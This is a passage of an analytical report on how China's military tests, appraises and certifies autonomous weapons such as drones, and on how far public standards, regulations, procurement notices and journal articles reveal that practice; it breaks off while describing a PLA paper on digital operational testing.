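# What Open Sources Can Show About How China's Military Certifies Autonomous Systems

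## How China's military approves new weapons

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, puts new weapons through a set series of tests and official reviews before fielding them (issuing them to operational units for regular use). The PLA calls this process test and appraisal (试验鉴定). Successful designs receive certification, an official decision based on test evidence that a type of system may enter service. Chinese authorities have published the names of the steps and many of the rules for the related paperwork, but almost nothing about how any particular weapon fared.

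Autonomous systems are machines that select and carry out some actions without a human directing each one. When the PLA displays one, it is hard for outsiders to know whether anyone certified it, and against what standard. For example, photographs from the southern city of Zhuhai, where Airshow China 2026 opens on December 7, show the FH-97A, a combat drone from the state-owned maker Feihong, with Chinese air force insignia on its fuselage. *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (2026), a UA.News article relaying a report by the defense site The War Zone, notes that the insignia alone do not confirm that the drone has entered service or completed operational testing. The same caution applies to most sightings of this sort.

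### The department in charge

The Central Military Commission (CMC), the high command that Xi Jinping chairs, oversees weapons development, procurement and testing through its Equipment Development Department (EDD). The EDD inherited a long-standing conflict between the military and the defense industry. Cheung (2017), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of China’s Defense Industry and Acquisition System*, writes that before 1998 military officers ran one half of the acquisition system and a state commission representing the defense industry ran a competing half. The military wanted weapons that arrived on time and met its specifications, but manufacturers faced little competition and had little reason to meet these demands. In 1998 the PLA set up a General Armament Department, which gradually took control of acquisition from the industry side. The EDD replaced it in January 2016 as part of that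 year's reforms.

Testing was part of the case for the new arrangement. In an interview with 81.cn (2019), the PLA's news website, Wang Changqin credited the EDD with strengthening centralized leadership over equipment work. He also named two quality policies: lifelong liability for the people responsible, and a test and appraisal system meant to ensure that equipment suits real combat.

One of the EDD's bureaus handles test and appraisal. The department also issues national military standards (GJB, from the Chinese), which are the most detailed public account of how approval should work.

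### From performance test to in-service assessment

The CMC Equipment Development Department's *Terms for equipment procurement contract surveillance* (GJB 11057-2023) is the clearest Chinese source for the sequence. It is a glossary for the officers who supervise weapons contracts, and it officially defines every step, though it is not the testing regulation itself.

Testing starts from the test master plan (试验总案), which sets out what the testers will measure, how and when they will test, the resources they need, the level of approval the item requires and the units proposed for the work. The later reviews are also based on this plan.

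In the performance test (性能试验), testers check the equipment against the technical figures in its development requirements and look for the limits of its performance. The manufacturer runs one part, the performance verification test, during development. An official test and appraisal institution organizes the other part, the performance appraisal test, which supplies evidence for both official decisions that follow.

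The first of those decisions is status appraisal (状态鉴定). Reviewers judge whether the equipment's performance meets the documents that launched the program: the project approval, the overall development requirements and the test master plan. They also examine the equipment's digital model. The appraisal settles the design. Under the CMC Equipment Development Department's *Configuration management* (2022), or GJB 3206B-2022, the parties use the status appraisal review to establish a "product baseline" for a small trial production run. A baseline is a formally confirmed set of documents, data or reference samples, and engineers judge every later change against it.

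The trial run lets the manufacturer prove its production process and supplies equipment for the operational test (作战试验). In this test, testers recreate conditions close to a real battlefield, including an opponent. They assess whether the equipment can perform its mission and suits the troops who will use it, and explore how best to use it. This step is fairly new for some branches. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment*, an article on American practice, describes operational testing of Chinese space equipment as newly required and very difficult.

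The next step is approval for fielding (列装定型), which for most purposes is certification. Reviewers judge the weapon's performance, combat effectiveness and suitability against its mission, basing their judgment on realistic test results. They also assess whether China can supply the parts securely and from its own sources, whether quality is consistent from one item to the next, whether the factory can produce in quantity, and whether the manuals and data going to the troops are good enough to plan operations with. The review sets the baseline for full production.

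In-service assessment (在役考核) follows once units have the equipment. Evaluators check how well it meets the needs of the troops who operate and maintain it.

English keyword searches can miss this sequence because the names of its stages are translated in different ways. The EDD itself translates status appraisal as "configuration qualification" and approval for fielding as "fielded finalization", so it is safer to search for the Chinese terms.

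The definitions give only an outline of the standards used to review a weapon. An outsider can learn that reviewers compared a drone with its project approval, its development requirements and its test master plan. Each of these documents is specific to one program, and the PLA does not normally publish them, so the public does not know exactly what requirements the drone had to meet.

It is even less clear who is responsible for approval. The CMC Equipment Development Department identifies only who runs the two parts of the performance test. Its definition of fielding approval refers to "prescribed authority and procedures" without naming the body that holds the authority, and the glossary doesn't give the title of a final certificate. The most concrete evidence of approval in the configuration standard is a stamp on the technical documents. Roles have also been unclear within the PLA. In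 *国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示*, an article on foreign operational testing of electronic warfare equipment, Wang (2019), an author in a PLA unit, called for a clearer division of duties at each stage between the departments that manage testing and the forces that carry it out.

Weapons also don't always go through every listed step, or go through the steps in order. Some items go through status appraisal only, and the CMC Equipment Development Department lets the parties set the full production baseline at that point. If the PLA treated an autonomy package this way, there would be no separate fielding decision for an outsider to find. The same standard allows production to begin before fielding approval, with permission, and lists batches already delivered among the versions of a weapon that can exist by then. Cheung found that, in practice, programs overlapped or skipped phases, and the PLA put batches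 of one or two platforms into operational service before ordering more. Corruption in procurement and testing can distort the process further. A drone in air force colors, even at an air force base, may have come by any of these routes.

### The 2022 regulations

The Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment, which Xi signed in February 2022, should determine who decides whether to approve a new weapon. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022), they contain 56 articles in 11 chapters and took effect on February 10. Xinhua described them as the fundamental rule for testing and appraising military equipment, covering the basic tasks, contents and management mechanisms of that work.

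Grevatt's *China introduces equipment testing guidelines*, from the defense publisher Janes, gives a fuller summary. It lists the areas the regulations govern: status appraisals, performance testing, "combat trials", in-service assessments and "installation assessments". The last phrase is almost certainly another translation of 列装定型. If so, the list matches the five steps in the EDD's glossary, which is good evidence that the glossary reflects the binding rules. Grevatt also reports that the regulations are meant to reflect the PLA's interest in intelligentization (智能化), its term for building artificial intelligence into its forces and operations. However, the published summaries contain no test method or pass mark for an AI system.

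In *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules*, Chan quotes Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, as saying that the rules' main aim was to let the PLA make the final decision because it is the consumer. His reading fits the PLA's history of friction with manufacturers, but he doesn't specify which office within the military makes the decision.

The full text of the regulations does not appear to be public. Xinhua's notice and the press coverage that followed give only the number of articles, the topics and the aims. The CMC usually handles such rules this way. When it introduced procurement regulations in November 2021, Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez noted in *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations* that very few details had emerged. Xinhua's notice of the revised rules on equipment research, *Xi signs order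 to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025), likewise gave only the number of articles and chapters (49 in eight), a starting date of March 1 and a list of topics. The apparent lack of a public text for the 2022 regulations is therefore weak evidence that autonomous weapons receive special treatment.

The GJB standards are easier to find. A Chinese space research institute and an aeronautics university have copies on their websites, and the standards are far more detailed than the news reports. But at the decisive points, they refer to rules that are not public. For example, the configuration standard requires the tests for approval to follow the approval rules.

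### Certification, acceptance and demonstration

When a newspaper reports that the PLA has "approved" a drone, it may be referring to any of three events, including certification and acceptance. Certification allows a design to enter service. Acceptance (检验验收) is the inspection of each delivery. Under the CMC Equipment Development Department's *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (2023), military representatives check the delivered items against the contract and the approved drawings. If the items match, the military and the manufacturer both sign a certificate of conformity.

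Acceptance checks whether a weapon matches its design, without evaluating the design itself. A drone could match its drawings exactly and still mistake a fishing boat for a patrol craft because the contract did not require it to tell them apart. A genuine acceptance certificate would show that the PLA got what it ordered, but it would not prove that the drone had undergone an operational test.

A demonstration establishes less than an operational test. The CMC Equipment Development Department has a separate term for demonstrations in advanced research, where engineers try out a new concept or technical approach early to reduce the risks of developing it. A machine can fly impressively at this stage before it has any development requirements, let alone a ruling on whether it meets them. Public shows serve other purposes. Collin Koh, a security researcher in Singapore, told Reuters that the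 Zhuhai event has an extremely important element of strategic signaling for China, according to HotNews.ro's *China se pregătește să își etaleze roboții-soldați și cele mai moderne avioane*. Exhibitors also choose the route, the weather and the task, while in an operational test an opponent is supposed to make some of those choices.

### Designs that do not stay fixed

Every check in the Chinese sequence refers back to a baseline, a description of the equipment that officials confirmed at a particular moment. Learning-enabled systems, whose behavior comes from training on data, fit this process poorly. Engineers can freeze a trained model before the tests and control its versions like other software, but testers cannot predict from design drawings how it will act in untested conditions. The same amount of testing therefore supports a narrower conclusion than it would for a wing or an engine.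 The problem grows if the model keeps changing after approval, because the version in service is no longer the one that was tested. Feihong advertises this kind of change as a strength. Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026) reports that Feihong's Hongshan system, which coordinates groups of drones and other unmanned vehicles, can take in new algorithms quickly and refine its tactics using data from operational confrontations. The CMC Equipment Development Department requires manufacturers to keep a dedicated record of software changes to prototypes in official tests, and to classify design changes so that the buyer can review the larger ones. But the main text of its standard has no rule for changes that come from retraining, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a retrained Hongshan would need a new appraisal,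 a signature or nothing.

### What a complete record would hold

Someone with full access to the files could settle whether the PLA had certified a given drone. The Chinese standards give a fair idea of what those files should contain:

- The requirements, meaning the project approval and the overall development requirements (研制总要求), which state what the system has to do.
- The test master plan, with the measures, the methods and the units proposed to carry out the tests.
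- The test data and their analysis. An older standard, the PLA General Armaments Department's *Quality management requirements of large scale test* (2004), already treated the analysis of results, a summary and archiving as parts of any large weapons test.
- The failures, each with its cause and its remedy. The PLA's procedure for this has the name "return to zero" (归零). Engineers must locate the fault, explain its mechanism, reproduce it, show that the fix works and look for the same weakness elsewhere.
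- The waivers. A deviation permit (偏离许可) allows a departure from the specification before manufacture, and a concession (让步) lets a nonconforming item through afterward. Equipment bound for the performance appraisal test or the operational test should receive neither for a serious departure, such as one that affects human safety.
- The decision: who took it, when, for which version and on what conditions.
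- The operating limits, meaning the circumstances in which the evidence holds. For an autonomous drone these would include weather, jamming, types of target and the degree of human control.

For a learning-enabled system, the file would also need to include the exact model version, a description of the training data and a rule on who may retrain the model.

Much of this material probably exists for the major programs. *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by people from a PLA unit, describes one type of equipment whose many tests produced a large amount of data. The PLA had trouble sharing the data even internally, because nobody had settled what to share and with whom, the coding was inconsistent, and there were no rules for the online interfaces. A record that isn't public may therefore still exist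 in parts, spread across several unconnected military databases.

Outsiders have to rely on public sources. Published standards and official notices show how the process is supposed to run. Journal articles by officers and engineers contain proposals and sometimes complaints. In *Reflection on the digital transformation needs of equipment testing and appraisal*, for example, Tang (2024), writing from a PLA unit, said that current test and appraisal work could not meet the needs of the new system. Procurement notices, including requests for proposals (RFPs) that invite suppliers to bid, show what testing equipment and services the PLA has tried to buy. Patents and papers on prototypes describe what inventors have designed and sometimes built. State media reports, parades and airshows show the hardware that the authorities are willing to reveal.

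## Three views of what open sources can show

Analysts who use these sources mostly agree about what they contain but disagree about what they prove. One view is that public documents, read in bulk, reveal what the PLA is doing. Another is that they show discussion and ambition but not practice. A third is that a public text is a message some institution has authorized, so it is good evidence of what that institution commits itself to or wants people to believe, and weaker evidence of anything else.

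### Reading the documents in bulk

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) make a confident case for public documents in *China's AI Arsenal*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. The researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined thousands of procurement requests that the PLA published over three years. They report that the PLA is prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, track ships, and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Other requests covered deepfake tools and software to help commanders make decisions. Many requests set short development timelines, which the researchers read as a sign of fast, fairly cheap experimentation with existing technology.

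They say their own analysis shows that "the PLA is delivering," though they grant that Chinese state media may oversell new uncrewed vehicles. The breadth of the requests matters to them as much as any single request, because they see in it a change across the whole force, where a skeptic might see separate projects.

One reason to take procurement requests more seriously than publicity is that a buyer who describes a requirement wrongly will get the wrong product. Officers have no such motive for accuracy when they brief a newspaper. Similar requests from many units are also harder to dismiss than one odd request, which may reflect a single officer's enthusiasm.

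Researchers have also used this method before. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* describes how John Costello and Joe McReynolds searched bidding and tender documents and other online data to work out the make-up of the Strategic Support Force, the PLA branch then responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare. Chinese officials seem to think that such documents reveal sensitive information. Victor (2024), in *China's Thickening Information Fog*, reports that the country's internet regulator told data providers to restrict foreign access to procurement documents, patents and academic journals. But the instruction also covered official statistical yearbooks, so it is weak evidence of how revealing any particular notice was.

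The word "delivering" needs some care because the examples that follow it in the essay are of work under way: drone swarms that the PLA is developing, and robot dogs and humanoid robots that it is asking manufacturers and researchers to build. Bresnick and colleagues make a few claims about systems in use, such as sensors that China has deployed to monitor undersea activity and AI simulations that troops use in training. But they don't discuss test and appraisal, and they name no autonomous weapon that has passed an operational test. They also point out that deploying autonomous drones effectively in combat is much harder than developing them, and they allow that some of the PLA's AI systems may fail. Their evidence shows that the PLA's testers should have plenty to test, but it doesn't show how they test it.

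### Practice out of sight

Stokes (2024) was more cautious in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, his testimony to a US congressional commission. Stokes, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that China was doing extensive research and experimentation with military AI, but that open-source information about the PLA fielding specific AI systems remained sparse.

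Autonomy is hard to observe partly because satellites can photograph ships and aircraft but not software. A drone entirely under remote control can look the same from outside as one that chooses its own targets. Photographs of the FH-97A, which Stokes listed as still in development, show a good deal about its airframe but very little about its AI. He judged at the time that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. That judgment is now almost three years old and has held up less well than his explanation of why autonomy is hard to observe, because the PLA has since paraded many new uncrewed systems.

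Amy Nelson and Gerald Epstein reached a similar conclusion after they searched open sources, convened specialists and drew on existing scholarship to study AI in the Strategic Support Force. In a summary published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, they wrote that how China intends to integrate AI into the PLA "remains opaque."

Victor, who has worked as a senior China analyst at the US Department of Defense, distinguishes secrets from mysteries. Secrets are facts that somebody is hiding, such as war plans and the details of classified weapons, and open sources rarely reveal them. Mysteries are questions with no concrete answer on file, such as what Chinese leaders intend, and open sources usually provide the foundation for answering them. Certification mostly involves secrets. Whether a particular drone passed its operational test is a secret, because the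 answer should be in a file. How far PLA commanders would trust the drone in a war is closer to a mystery, and their published writing may be more useful for judging that.

Military writing can also mislead readers who mistake plans for facts. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, warns that PLA publications often don't distinguish the capabilities and doctrine that exist from those the military wants or plans. He considers most of this innocent, since any modern military needs its professionals to discuss equipment and tactics openly, and most of what they write is opinion. An article on how the PLA should test a drone swarm may therefore be sincere and well argued without describing a test that anyone has run.

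Even a long official study may cover little beyond theory. FAS's *How would China fight a war against the US?* describes *Chinese Tactics*, a 250-page US Army manual from 2021 that draws mainly on open sources. By its own account, the manual presents PLA theory largely as the PLA wrote it and generally leaves out what units do in practice, so American troops who train with it are preparing to fight the PLA as its theory describes it.

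The supply of documents is also shrinking. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the main archive of Chinese academic journals and theses. Victor says access partly returned in 2024, but some journals related to national security stayed closed. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris 2026) describes further controls on online military information, which the Chinese authorities issued in February 2025. The restricted subjects include undisclosed details of how the PLA develops and tests weapons. A fall in the number of articles or posts about testing after early 2025 could therefore reflect the new rules, even if the amount of testing has not changed.

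A weakness of this view is that it is hard to disprove. If practice is hidden, the lack of public test results is as consistent with a PLA that tests its drones rigorously as with one that barely tests them. Stokes partly avoids this problem by making predictions that later evidence could contradict. For example, he expected the PLA to adopt AI for maintenance and logistics relatively early because commercial firms already used similar tools.

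### Texts as authorized messages

A third group of analysts starts by asking who issued a text. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) quotes a rule from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese media: the authority of an official comment depends on the issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. An editorial in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, therefore carries great weight. The approach dates from a time when few foreigners could enter China. Erickson, in *Studying a Closing China*, recommends a 2024 collection in which Miller and three other veteran scholars revive that period's methods.

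For military books, Mattis favors guidelines from the CNA Corporation, an American research organization. Authoritative works tend to have principal editors and an editorial committee instead of individual authors, and the relevant PLA departments will have coordinated on the text. His standard example, in *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (2015), compares two well-known books. Thirty-five researchers at the Academy of Military Science, which reports to the CMC, produced *The Science of Military Strategy* and coordinated it with the relevant departments, while two colonels wrote *Unrestricted Warfare* as individuals. Mattis thinks an analyst who relies on the colonels' book can say little about how the PLA has decided to fight.

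Applied to the sources on weapons approval, these rules give roughly the following order, with the most authoritative texts first.

| Type of text | Example | Who stands behind it | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | The 2022 test and appraisal regulations; GJB standards | The CMC and its Equipment Development Department | The official procedure |
| Defense white papers | *China's Military Strategy* (2015) | The Chinese government | Basic terms and policies |
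| Coordinated reference works | *The Science of Military Strategy* | A military academy, after consulting PLA departments | Settled thinking about war |
| Leading military journals | *China Military Science* | The academy that publishes the journal | Current thinking and live debates |
| Works by individuals | *Unrestricted Warfare*; an engineer's article on testing | The named authors | Opinions, proposals and complaints |

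Procurement notices don't fit this order well, because a unit with no say over doctrine is still an authoritative source on what it wants to buy.

Analysts can read texts as messages without dismissing them as lies. Mattis writes of China's defense white papers that "useful propaganda must contain truth." He recommends them for terminology, concepts and policies, but advises against using them to judge what the PLA can do. Victor argues that because the Party censors the media so tightly, what they publish closely reflects its preferences, and a change in the content can signal a change in policy.

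The message may have several audiences, though. The Asan Forum notes that a line about defeating Taiwanese independence could both deter Taiwan and satisfy nationalists at home. A report on a new combat drone could likewise be meant to worry foreign militaries, attract export customers or please Chinese readers, and it could do any of these even if the drone had not passed its tests.

High rank doesn't guarantee that a text is specific, current or true. Party documents call for "world-class forces" by the middle of the century without defining the term. Morris considers the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* the best available, and the main text on how the PLA would conduct campaigns dates from 2006, before the PLA began planning for AI and autonomous systems. The clearest warning comes from Xi, the highest-ranking issuer in China. In 2015 he pledged that China would not militarize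 the Spratlys, a disputed island group in the South China Sea, but satellite images soon showed otherwise, according to The Asan Forum.

The ranking has another limit when the subject is testing. Analysts developed it to identify official policy and doctrine, where rank and knowledge often go together, but in testing they may not. A junior engineer who has spent years on a test range has no authority to speak for the PLA, but may know far more about how it tests drones than the committee that wrote a strategy textbook. Morris finds some defense-industry journals so technical that only mathematicians or engineers can follow them. Though low-ranking and hard to read, their articles may be among the most useful sources on certification.

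### Where the views part

Few of these analysts fit neatly under one heading. Stokes stresses secrecy, yet he takes his list of the PLA's main interests in AI from an earlier CSET study of 343 equipment contracts. Bresnick and colleagues rely on bulk reading, but they treat China's September 2025 military parade as a message about how the PLA intends to use new technology. Morris calls doctrinal texts "guideposts, not predictors" and regrets how few are available. He also recommends Chinese social media accounts as some of the only timely sources on new weapons and their testing. The differences are easiest to see in five inferences an outsider might want to make.

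The first inference is from an article about testing to the PLA's own practice. An engineer who writes about testing autonomous systems may have run such tests or may only have read about them. The Asan Forum warns that it can be hard to tell well-informed Chinese experts from those who are merely prolific. Bulk readers can hope that errors will cancel out across hundreds of articles, but they will only if the authors err independently. If most of them borrowed from the same foreign manual, a large sample will mostly repeat that manual. An analyst who ranks texts would look at each author's employer, which at least shows who had the opportunity to see a test.

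The PLA can buy its most sensitive systems without publishing a procurement notice, and outsiders don't know what share of its AI work the public notices represent. Still, the requests that Bresnick and colleagues reviewed covered some sensitive areas, including deepfakes. Researchers could measure the gap by checking how many of the autonomous systems known to be in service appeared in public notices.

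Military displays can be interpreted in all three ways. An analyst who has already seen the PLA request drone swarms may take a swarm on parade as confirmation that the program produced something. An analyst who stresses secrecy would say that the vehicles on the trucks reveal nothing about their software or test results. An analyst who reads texts as messages would see the parade as the leadership's statement about the force it wants people to see, which it could make with approved weapons, prototypes or both.

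Analysts could also reasonably disagree about whether the PLA waits for approval before fielding a system. Xi signed the 2022 regulations, so by Miller's rule they are strong evidence that the PLA's leaders want weapons to go through the official tests. Secrecy most limits what outsiders can learn about whether commanders comply. The short timelines in the procurement requests might be consistent with the PLA giving new systems to units for trials before any formal decision, but the requests alone can't establish that it does so. Corruption could also make a signed approval less reliable than it appears. Stokes mentioned reports of corruption in parts of China's nuclear missile forces.

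Silence is perhaps the hardest evidence to interpret, because Chinese authorities have kept quiet about both failures and successes. They stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate in 2023 after it reached a record 21.3%. When publication resumed in January 2024, the rate was 14.9%, and Victor reports that economists disagree about whether the new figures come from a better method or hide the problem. They had also kept quiet about a military advance. Morris recalls press reports from October 2021 that China had tested a nuclear-capable weapon that enters orbit before it strikes. The technology's sophistication surprised US intelligence officials. If the PLA publishes nothing about how an autonomous drone performed in its tests, that silence alone can't show whether the drone failed, did very well or was never tested.

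## Whether journal articles describe the PLA's own testing

The PLA does not publish its test results, but Chinese officers, engineers and academics write fairly freely about how to test autonomous weapons, and some are blunt about what they think is wrong. A few of their journal articles come close to being reports of PLA tests. Many others propose tests or describe what the Americans do, and the difference isn't always obvious from the title.

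### The Roadblocks study

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) collects many of these complaints. Bresnick, who later co-wrote the CSET essay on procurement requests, searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure for articles from 2020 to 2022. He checked the title and abstract of every result and read in full the 130 articles that dealt with military AI. Fifty-nine discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology, and he recorded the concerns and recommendations in each.

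Members of the PLA or its universities and academies wrote 20 of the 59 papers. Staff of companies and institutes in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Eight papers gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear defense links, and one came from researchers at a government ministry. More than three-quarters of the papers appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies.

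Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI. They also had doubts about the technology, especially about whether anyone could explain or predict its behavior. Several worried about data. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others pointed out that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on exercise data may behave differently in a war. Testers who want to recreate a battle presumably lack combat data too.

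The authors agreed that troops need good tests before they can trust an intelligent weapon, but they saw many difficulties with testing. Nobody can try out an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the tests can be dangerous and expensive. The authors also found the test standards inadequate and thought it hard to measure how intelligent a system is. Some proposed remedies, including test standards for drone swarms, shared datasets for testing AI-guided missiles, and dedicated sites for testing unmanned equipment. Bresnick notes that the authors wrote more about setting up or improving tests than about problems with the existing ones.

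He says it is unclear how closely the authors' perceptions match reality, since many of them work outside the PLA and even officers may not know about the latest systems or have permission to discuss them. He does not claim that the authors influence anyone. Censorship may have removed some articles and softened others. But he thinks the authors had little reason to mislead, because they were writing mainly for other Chinese specialists.

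Because openly criticizing the PLA can harm a career, Bresnick counted an author's recommendation of a technology as evidence of a perceived weakness, even when the author did not call the present situation inadequate. This is reasonable for a study of what Chinese experts worry about, but riskier for a study of what the PLA has, because people also recommend improving things that already work.

The endnotes show how many papers stand behind each complaint about testing.

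| Complaint | Papers cited | Subjects of those papers |
|---|---|---|
| Testers cannot cover every scenario | 1 | Arms control for lethal autonomous weapons |
| Tests may themselves be unsafe | 1 | The same arms control paper |
| Tests cost too much, or lack standards | 4 | Standards for intelligent weapons; air-to-surface weapons; military uses of AI; the limits of military AI |
| Intelligence is hard to measure, which undermines trust | 1 | The same paper on the limits of military AI |

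Going by their titles, none of the five papers is mainly about testing. Four came out before the test and appraisal regulations took effect in February 2022, and the fifth appeared the following month. Even if all five are accurate, they describe a system that had not yet had time to respond to the current rules. They are also too few to give strong support to Bresnick's conclusion that, according to their authors, weak standards and testing are among the most serious threats to the linked combat systems the PLA wants to build.

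### What the search left out

The number is small partly because of how Bresnick searched. He looked for titles or abstracts that paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "deterrence," "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability," or that paired "artificial intelligence" with "weapon." (His appendix prints the Chinese word for deterrence next to the English "nuclear weapons," probably by mistake, but anyone who repeats the search should check it.) These terms suit a study of AI and strategy, but none of them means test, appraisal, evaluation or standard.

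Bresnick's search would have missed at least one important article. *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*, by Liang, Hou and colleagues at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, surveys American and Chinese work on testing drone swarms, the same subject that Bresnick's authors mention in passing. It came out in December 2020, well within his period. But its title and abstract refer to "unmanned swarms" and "military equipment," and contain neither the Chinese word for weapon nor the one for artificial intelligence.

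Bresnick didn't set out to sample the testing literature, so the share of his papers that discuss testing is not a reliable estimate of how common such complaints are. His appendix also suggests that the sample doesn't represent that literature. It lists the seven most common author affiliations in the 59 papers, led by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), and none of the seven is a test range.

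### RAND's comparison of journals and the press

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed newer material for RAND, an American research organization, in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. They covered more than 100 journal articles and press items from January 2024 to July 2025. The journal articles came from 16 titles, some belonging to PLA bodies and others civilian or defense-industry journals in which PLA researchers often publish. The team added journals to its list as it came across them, and also went through the publications of faculty at NUDT's College of Intelligence Science.

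Many of the journals don't offer full text online, so the team had only an abstract or a summary for some articles. This limits research on testing more than research on engineers' interests. An abstract is usually enough to show that an engineer is working on swarm navigation, but the number of trials, the type of drone and the failures are more likely to be in the body of the article, if the author gives them at all.

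Most of the research concerned the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Topics included spotting small drones, recognizing the operating modes of enemy radars, planning routes for swarms and dividing targets among them. A smaller share dealt with logistics. The research also covered obstacles, including a shortage of real-world data, commanders' limited understanding of AI, and the risk that an enemy would deceive or hack the systems.

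The comparison with the press is the most useful part of the review for judging practice. Army, navy and air force units had all reported using AI to manage warehouses, and many accounts described AI in education and simulated training. But for two of the PLA's main ambitions, making combat decisions faster and having several machines work together, Wang and colleagues found "only conceptual discussions" in PLA publications, with no evidence of concrete applications or published results.

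That finding covers only 19 months and a set of journals that, judging by their titles, includes none devoted to testing. The review also mentions a state television program from January 2026, after that period ended, which reported that NUDT researchers had tried out swarm-control software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200. If the program was accurate, the work had gone beyond concepts, though a university team flying its own software falls far short of an official operational test.

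The contrast between warehouses and weapons could mean that the PLA has made more progress with AI in warehouses, or that warehouses are safer to write about. Wang and colleagues suggest that the press puts more weight on political correctness than the journals do and may leave out awkward weaknesses. They also warn that journal findings might not represent what the PLA does in practice. They propose tracking field tests, exercises and deployments to see how often ideas from the journals reach operational use. Without that figure, an analyst who finds ten articles on a technique can't reliably estimate the chance that any unit uses it.

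One article in their sample, published by Ding Haibin and Cui Jun in 2025, bears directly on testing. It proposed a platform to bring together equipment test data from different sources so that more people could share it. Two years earlier, Ye, Fu and colleagues described the PLA's trouble sharing test data. A practical problem is more likely to be real when two groups of authors describe it in such specific terms than when one author makes a general remark about backwardness.

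### Criticism by way of foreign examples

Chinese authors may also be discussing their own military when they appear to be discussing someone else's. Metcalf (2022) explains in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* that a PLA researcher who worries about who would be accountable for an autonomous weapon's mistakes may not want to tell the PLA to worry about it, because making policy recommendations is the Communist Party's business. The researcher can instead summarize Western scholars who raise the problem, so that Chinese readers notice the concern without the researcher having made a recommendation.

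Metcalf, of the University of Virginia, gives the example of two NUDT scientists who wrote in 2021 about the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons. The PLA funded their research, yet every work they cited came from outside China. They concluded that the best weapon system currently combines humans and machines.

By the same logic, an article on why American testers struggle with autonomous drones could be a comment on Chinese testers. It could equally be an ordinary literature review by someone who reads English and has no access to Chinese test data. Metcalf advises readers to compare several sources and consider how and why authors raise some issues and avoid others. But his subject is ethics, which the Party treats as political, and an engineer who complains about a simulator may run less risk than someone writing about ethics.

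Some PLA authors criticize Chinese work directly. Tang, writing from a PLA unit, stated that current test and appraisal work falls short, and Liang and colleagues called Chinese research on evaluating how swarms cooperate in combat basically blank. An analyst who assumes that PLA authors always write indirectly can misread any summary of American problems as an admission about China's own.

### Lessons from America

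Many journal articles describe how another country, usually the United States, tests its weapons. They typically end with lessons for China under the heading 启示, which translators often render as "enlightenment."

*Evolution and Enlightenment of the U.S. Military Equipment T&E Theory*, written by Yang, He and colleagues for a December 2022 conference in Zhengzhou, follows the pattern closely. It covers American testing from artillery trials in the early 1900s to the 2012 "shift left" policy, which brings combat conditions into earlier tests. It then advises China to plan its test facilities centrally, use "shift left" selectively, and keep operational tests independent. The paper gives American spending on test ranges over two decades and the number of projects those ranges support each year (about 2,000), but no comparable figure for China.

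The few sentences about China are more revealing than the history. The authors write that research or industrial departments generally carry out performance tests, mostly in laboratories, so some problems are found only in the operational test and delay approval. They also say that developers and producers remain important participants in both kinds of test. This seems to conflict with the EDD's 2023 glossary, which puts an official institution in charge of the performance appraisal test. The authors may have been describing older arrangements, practice that differed from the rules, or only the part of the performance test that manufacturers run. They cite no source and name no weapon, so the passage doesn't show which explanation is right.

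Eight of the ten entries in their reference list are Chinese articles about foreign testing, and three of those eight have the same lead author. Liang and colleagues likewise take much of their account of American testing from one Chinese article posted on WeChat in 2017. Ten articles that make the same point about American practice may therefore rest on far fewer than ten independent sources.

The recommendations can also go out of date. Wang, the PLA author who wrote about electronic warfare in 2019, recommended progress in theory, regulations, management, facilities and training. Xi signed new test and appraisal regulations three years later. Nothing shows that the article influenced them, but anyone who cites it today as evidence of poor regulations is describing the period before the new ones.

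A more recent article, *Research on US Military Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), explains an American plan to treat testing as a continuous process and presents it partly as a response to AI and autonomous systems. It also offers insights for the digital transformation of weapons testing. The article shows that Chinese specialists had studied the American idea by 2024, but not that the PLA had adopted it. Shared vocabulary can make study and adoption easy to confuse.

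### Inside two testing papers

Some authors do report work of their own. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare* (2024), Zhong (钟), Zhang (张) and Wu (吴) of PLA Unit 63966 in Beijing propose running operational tests on digital models. Their method divides a test into subsystems, models the terrain and other surroundings, and then improves the models through a repeated cycle of modeling, testing and verification.

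The paper applies the method to designing, conducting and evaluating an operational test of one item, which the Chinese abstract calls "certain equipment" and the English abstract calls "a certain tank." It reports that the platform produced the performance measures needed, and that digital testing was quicker, cheaper, more compatible and easier to use than testing with real equipment.

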